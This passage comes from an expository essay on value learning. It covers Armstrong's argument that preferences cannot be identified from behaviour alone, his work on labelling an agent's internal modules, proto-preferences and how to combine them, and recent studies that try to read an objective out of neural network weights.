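A rich model of Bob creates a new difficulty, which a critic raised in the comments on the non-human Alice post. A model of another person includes that person's models and wants, so Alice's program may contain a representation of Bob wanting her to guess Dolphin. To learn what Alice wants, we need a way to tell which wants in her program are hers.

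### Black boxes, white boxes and tuna

In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong returned to the problem of labels and distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, we can run the agent in any environment and see what it does, which gives us its policy. With *white-box* access, we can also follow its algorithm. With *structured white-box* access, we also know what each part of the algorithm means. One commenter compared white-box access to stepping through a program's source code with all the names replaced by random strings.

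Complete knowledge of Alice's behaviour does not determine her algorithm, nor does complete knowledge of her algorithm determine her goal. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since one can always add calculations that don't affect it. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a very effective criterion for choosing among these algorithms, but that it fails as a criterion for labelling the parts of the chosen one.

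Armstrong's example is a diagram of an agent with three modules. Observations feed into "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed into an "action selector". If we treat the labels as mere names, we can put any label on any module, and Armstrong calls one of them "Tuna". To prevent this, we could require the labels to fit the original arrows, but the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules have the same arrows, so we could still swap their labels.

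Nothing fixes the size of the modules either. We could shrink beliefs and preferences to a pair of wires that pass information along, and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the real boundaries are.

A commenter objected that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter to describe. For example, when hockey teams change ends after the first period, the change is easy to describe if we keep what each team wants separate from how it plays. Armstrong replied that humans find this division easy because they have a theory of mind, and that an agent without one might not. He agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically.

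Armstrong's own solution is to add assumptions until only something that is clearly a preference fits the label. For example, assuming that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs would be enough to tell the two modules in the diagram apart. For humans, we could add that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises, or that red faces and shouting indicate anger. Someone has to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can give us at most white-box knowledge.

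The commenter who made the comparison with source code asked what happens if no part of the program corresponds to preferences. Preferences might instead be a function of many parts, and only onlookers would ever compute that function. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way we try to interpret the robot. He added that the programmer could label the variables, but another labelling might be clearer or more useful to us.

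Armstrong's poker program has no variable for how much Alice likes money. We infer from the "greater than" sign, and from what we think $P_{\text{win}}$ and "call" mean, that she wants it.

The same commenter pointed out that one can always write a program that calculates something called "preferences" and immediately deletes it. So a part that looks like a preference counts as one only if it also affects what the agent does.

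In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a modern version of the tuna problem. Researchers often explain a neural network by translating its internal states into the steps of an algorithm that people can understand. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. Most researchers allow only linear translations, but this restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information.

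### Reading objectives from neural networks

Neural networks are a good place to test Armstrong's idea. Researchers can see every weight, but the weights aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers can also train a network on an objective they choose and check whether someone can recover that objective by examining the network's internals.

The experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) resembles the poker example, with rules in place of goals. The researchers trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or that the brackets nested properly. The string ")(" passes only the first check. Models that were equally accurate on familiar strings followed different rules on new ones, and their internal structure helped predict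 which. Models with a certain kind of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the string, usually followed the nesting rule. But the researchers already knew the two candidate rules, so they only had to match each model to one of them.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the more open question of which game a network had been trained to play. Kundu trained four networks to play the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway, and gave the 13,586 weights of each to the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Claude had to name the game without running the network or seeing a list of candidates. It was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It named Pong and Freeway correctly five times out of five each, Breakout four times and Ms. Pac-Man never. It also recognised that two control networks were untrained.

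Kundu told Claude in the prompt that the game was on the Atari 2600, that the network's 128 inputs were the bytes of the console's memory, and which action each of the 18 outputs stood for. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across a road, and Claude noticed that the network favoured every action that included "up". For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to what it remembered about how those games use the console's memory. Kundu writes that "naming them is recall". Claude also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but remembered nothing that matched them.

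Claude made confident mistakes when labels were misleading. In another experiment, Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them with extra inputs and outputs so that their shapes would not reveal the tasks. The padded shape happened to match that of a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In the networks that balanced a pole, the padding had also made two pairs of outputs almost identical. Claude noticed this every time and attributed it to the lander's paired side engines. This is the $h_2$ problem again, since Claude used a correct observation about the internals to support the wrong objective.

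In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because the same goal can be realised in many ways. They concede that the classifiers' limitations might be to blame, and Kundu's results make this more plausible. When Kundu shuffled the hidden units of the Atari networks, which changes the order of the weights but not the behaviour, Claude still named the game in six of eight attempts, since it could work inwards from inputs and outputs with known meanings.

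People can find it hard to identify a goal even from a short list. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in Ms. Pac-Man, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people various explanations of an agent's decisions and asked them which of the four goals it had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw which parts of the screen most influenced the agent's next move were right 22.5% of the time. People did best, at 53%, when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, which is evidence about behaviour rather than internals.

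In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a known goal and looked for its beliefs. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal cell, then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what each cell contained from the model's internal activity. The probe classified 70–75% of cells correctly. It recognised the goal cell 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too.

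This gave Arghal and colleagues a way to separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of interest in the goal. They found that, on average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid that the probe had decoded. The model may have made those moves because it was wrong about where things were, just as Alice might fold a winning hand because she trusts Bob's manner. But across all the model's moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and about 82.5% on the decoded one, so the decoded grid was not a better guide to its behaviour overall.

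The researchers supplied the labels "agent", "goal", "wall" and "open", and assumed that the model was trying to reach the "goal" cell. The probe's ability to find that cell did not show this, since the probe could also find walls, which nobody concluded the model wanted to reach.

It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probe found. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once and at either the grid text or just before the answer. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had read the map, had no effect. That copy of the map may be like the "preferences" that a program calculates and then deletes.

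## Using human judgement to infer human preferences

We can infer a goal from an algorithm's structure only if we know what its parts mean. For humans, Armstrong proposed to get that knowledge from people, who constantly interpret one another and largely agree in their interpretations. For example, almost everyone thinks that being drunk makes a person less rational. A machine that recovered the internal models behind such judgements would have the normative assumptions that it could not get from behaviour alone.

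Armstrong had already suggested several of these assumptions, including that the regret people feel reveals something about their values and that people sometimes describe their values truthfully. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he admitted that the list looked ad hoc, but argued that every item on it was a way of getting at how humans judge rationality and preferences.

### Model fragments

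People rarely have a complete model of someone in mind. They just think "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude". A *model fragment* is the piece of an internal model that a person uses, often briefly, to judge a situation, an action or another person.

Some fragments are about wants ("I want chocolate now") and some are about rationality ("I'm irrational around them"). Others compare actions, like the advice to start a paper trail instead of relying on oral instructions. Some evaluate an outcome, like the remark that you were unlucky to break your foot, and some express surprise, for example that a friend has moved to France. The most complicated ones involve another person's point of view, as in "If she signed the check, he'd be in a good position", where one person's action is evaluated by its value to another.

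The two Carlas at the lunch counter eat the same lunches, but we could use fragments to tell them apart. The embarrassed Carla looks at the cake when her sister is there and thinks, "I'd love that, but she'll say I'm greedy." The weak-willed Carla takes the cake when she is alone and thinks, "I really shouldn't."

### Three ways to recover them

One of Armstrong's three routes is to look at the internal model directly, and it is the only one that needs access to the person's internals. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* ends by suggesting that brain imaging could do for humans what reading the code did for the poker program. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity and shows, to some extent, how a brain handles particular concepts and images.

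A scan has no variable names, however, so someone must establish that a pattern of activity is a thought about cake and that the thought is favourable. The obvious method is to show people cake and ask them what they think of it, which means trusting what they say. Armstrong later wrote that identifying a part of the brain as a pleasure centre would probably reduce the labelling needed, but would not eliminate it.

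The next route uses felt regret and surprise, which an observer can often see from outside. Armstrong compared felt regret to the error signal in temporal difference learning, a technique in which a machine adjusts its predictions by the gap between what it expected and what it got. In a single hand of poker, the gap is

$$\delta = \text{value of the result} - \text{value expected}.$$

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and Alice puts in 50 to call. If she wants money and thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, she expects to gain 85 chips. If she wants Bob and thinks she has a 10% chance of winning, she expects to lose 35 chips, and is glad to. She then wins and gains 100 chips, which is 15 chips better than she expected if she wants money, but 135 chips worse if she wants Bob. She calls in both cases, but is dismayed to win only if she wants Bob.

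Alice's facial expressions are part of her behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. Her double, who wants Bob but always acts like a money-lover, would smile whenever a money-lover would. The observer therefore has to assume that dismay means the result was worse than Alice hoped. Dismay also doesn't prove that she made a mistake, since a player who follows the odds will sometimes lose to the one hand in 990 that beats her. Similarly, surprise doesn't always mean that she had a bad model. Armstrong pointed out that a Codenames player has no time to run through every clue her teammate might give, so she already expects to be surprised, given her model of him.

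The remaining route is to treat certain statements in certain circumstances as roughly true reports of the speaker's internal model. Once someone has chosen the circumstances, this method also requires only behaviour. Armstrong expected people to choose them by introspection and by using their own models of other people. The alien who trusted emotional public speeches had chosen the wrong circumstances.

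A commenter on Kokotajlo's critique thought that what people say might be enough evidence. People say that they would exercise if they were more rational, and they would deny wanting nothing at all. The commenter argued that such remarks carry information about the decomposition as well as the policy, and that a decomposition should have to fit them. This seems to rule out the interpretation in which Carla has no wants and simply eats what she eats.

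Armstrong replied that a remark is a speech act, and that the observer still has to know whether it is true. The indifferent planner can produce Carla's protest that she has wants just as it produces her lunch order. The commenter's requirement would exclude that planner only if the decomposition had to make her remarks true. Assuming that they are true is sensible for many remarks, but it is a normative assumption.

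### The regress

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the follow-up about a non-human Alice, Armstrong called value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". The theorem rules it out in theory, but he thought researchers could extract the missing assumptions from the ones people already use, instead of deriving them from first principles. They could then resolve the contradictions in what people want, which he expected to be messy but feasible.

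A critic in the comments asked why it would be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that a machine could reuse the method to infer both Alice's and Carla's values, whereas learning Carla's values wouldn't help it learn Alice's. The critic replied that this might save computation but left the conceptual problem as hard as before.

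Armstrong regarded preferences as interpretations, so he also argued that people's shared methods of interpreting each other partly define human values. The critic objected that people's current judgements can be wrong. Suppose Carla's sister thinks Carla wants cake, but with more information and time to reflect would decide that Carla wants to be healthy. A machine that copies the sister's present judgement will order the wrong lunch. Correcting the error requires a model of how the sister's thinking falls short, which is the original problem with the sister in Carla's place. Another suggestion in the comments was to extract a person's whole method of interpretation and run it long enough to reach the answer that person would give on reflection.

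When Armstrong said that he was looking for "proto-preferences" in the brain, the critic replied that if preferences are unidentifiable, so are proto-preferences and the methods people use to infer preferences. Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting proto-preferences, but he didn't think either task was insoluble.

People often build partial models of real or hypothetical situations and label some actions or outcomes in them as better or worse than others. Armstrong calls such a model, together with its label, a *proto-preference*. The definition treats preferences about one's own preferences in the same way, so "I wish I cared less about cake" also counts.

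The definition stops the regress, because proto-preferences are mechanisms inside the brain and the theorem covers only behaviour. But Armstrong has to stipulate that these labelled models, suitably combined, amount to what the person wants. Someone who thinks that Carla's real wants are whatever she would endorse after years of reflection can reject this, and no brain scan would settle the disagreement. The concession also removes much of the reason for optimism in the follow-up, because the method people use to interpret each other easily may still be hard to extract.

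### What a machine would copy

The critic found the definition "usefully specific" and raised several further concerns. One was that a machine using a person's models would share her mistakes, such as wrong ideas about engineering that would stop her inventing nanotechnology. If the machine used its own models instead, it would need some way to translate her labels into them.

Another concern was that a machine searching through far more actions than Alice would consider will find more of the unusual cases where her models give bad answers. Those models also depend on her senses, habits, tools and social surroundings, all of which the machine would replace with its own.

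Armstrong answered with the small model "If someone is drowning, I should help them". Its terms are vague labels for complicated categories, and the machine must first learn what they mean. It can then treat the preference as strong in central cases and weaker towards the edges, where the person's preferences about her own preferences matter more. He expected "I should help them" to break down into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit". The machine should therefore help her save the drowning person if it can, and otherwise do the rescue itself, with nanotechnology if necessary.

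This reply deals well with mistakes, because wanting someone not to drown does not depend on a theory of engineering, but it is weaker on unusual cases. Reducing a preference's strength near the edge of a category helps only if the machine can identify the edge, and the critic worried that a powerful search would find cases that look central but are not.

Armstrong offered no test for separating Alice's own wants from those in her model of Bob, a problem the critic had also raised. If Alice is trying to please Bob, his wants can guide her choices as well as her predictions about him, so a want's influence on her choices does not show that it is her own. Armstrong also said that reflexes do not embody values, although a person's attitude to her own reflexes does count.

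Finally, the critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not identify people's models now or in ten years. Armstrong admitted that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience, and that for the moment it belonged mainly with "science fiction superpowers". He still thought neuroscience could establish, for example, that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. In the meantime, the definition could guide the use of ordinary methods. If a statement is reliable only when it matches the speaker's internal model, a machine could work out when people are likely to lie without programmers listing the occasions by hand. Despite these doubts, the critic was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other at the time.

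### Combining proto-preferences

Armstrong developed the idea into a research agenda in 2019. The first part is to identify proto-preferences, which he called partial preferences, and the second is to combine them into a *utility function*, which scores every possible state of the world on a single scale. In a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that people tended to have strong opinions about the second part, but that the first was more important because it defines the pieces to be combined.

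In one of his examples, a person is going to a film and would prefer to bring someone they like. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and whether the companion is there. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting that model, so we can infer little from this one preference about what they would want in general.

The agenda gives each proto-preference a weight according to how strongly the person holds it. To discover preferences the person isn't currently thinking about, the machine would ask brief hypothetical questions, since a long scenario might create a preference instead of revealing one. By default, it would then add up the weighted preferences about the world. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. Suppose the weak-willed Carla is choosing between cake and salad, and her liking for cake has a weight of 3 while her wish to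 be healthy has a weight of 2. The machine would rank cake above salad. If her wish to be less ruled by cravings halves the first weight to 1.5, it would rank salad above cake.

Preferences about what kind of person to be are combined differently, because Armstrong considers them more fragile. He suggests using a smoothed version of the minimum, so that none of them is neglected too much. For example, a life that satisfies two such preferences to degrees 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher total than one that satisfies them to degrees 0.5 and 0.4, but a much lower minimum. The procedure would therefore rank the second life higher.

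The design is deliberately untidy. Armstrong distrusts *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their preferences until they all fit together, because very simple preferences fit together most easily and the process may discard valuable ones. He wants a utility function mainly for its stability, since an agent without one tends to lose value pointlessly and may drift towards having one anyway. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences, and afterwards thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

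Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that underdefined values are harder to deal with than contradictory, changeable or manipulable ones, which are relatively easy. If a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like an authoritarian, for example, people may see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as part of democracy, which they should endure and oppose by democratic means. The situation has features of both, and someone who has never considered such a case may have no preference about it for a machine to find.

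One reader of the agenda disputed Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should already be able to group similar preferences and extend them to every possible universe. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. The reader thought people make progress on such questions by doing philosophy, so researchers might need to understand how philosophy works and teach it to an AI. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and said the difficulty belonged in the part of the agenda about what a person's mental symbols refer to. Moving it there does not help much. A machine could learn to recognize who is drunk or angry because people agree about that, but they have no comparable agreement about which strange physical systems are happy. Armstrong's precaution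 is to avoid futures so exotic that our moral categories break down.

### How many examples would be enough?

In another post, *Learning human preferences* (August 2020), Armstrong considered how much a machine would need to be told. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers might tell the machine that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. With a rough idea of what a preference is, it could then learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels.

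Without that start, all this writing is just more behaviour. The machine might be able to predict every word of a psychologist's paper and still learn nothing about which human choices are mistakes. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would check that the quotation was genuine, consider what Herodotus had lived through, and ask how war and people's values have changed since, rather than take the line as a measurement of anyone's preferences. Doing this requires the understanding of other minds that the machine is meant to learn.

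In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argued that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Hearing a high number and getting a better flavour both make people willing to pay more for chocolate, yet we call only the first a bias. Anchoring also has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The brain reuses its parts too, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. The machine might therefore form categories that match ours on the labelled examples but differ everywhere else. More intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not help an image classifier whose training data left the ambiguous cases unlabelled.

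A commenter on a short summary of the agenda was more hopeful, arguing that people recognise cats without being able to explain how, and that general learning methods handle cat pictures better than hand-built rules do. Armstrong accepted that the same methods might learn how humans interpret each other if they had data on it, but said this would not solve the problem of underdefined values.

Armstrong also applied both scenarios to the part of the brain that interprets other people, which he called the "Human Agency Interpreter". If a few examples are enough to isolate this part, the machine can use it to find everyone's preferences. If it is closely interconnected with the rest of the brain, the critic's regress returns, because the machine would already need a human understanding of minds to find the interpreter.

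Sammy Martin suggested in the comments that a machine could need fewer labels if it compared what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the same underlying preferences are behind both, the difference must come from bias. Armstrong found this useful. However, the comparison would miss biases that affect actions and approval equally, and a difference does not show whether the action or the approval is biased. Both Carlas might eat cake alone and tell their sister that they approve of salad, but the weak-willed one means it, while the embarrassed one is saying what she thinks her sister wants to hear.
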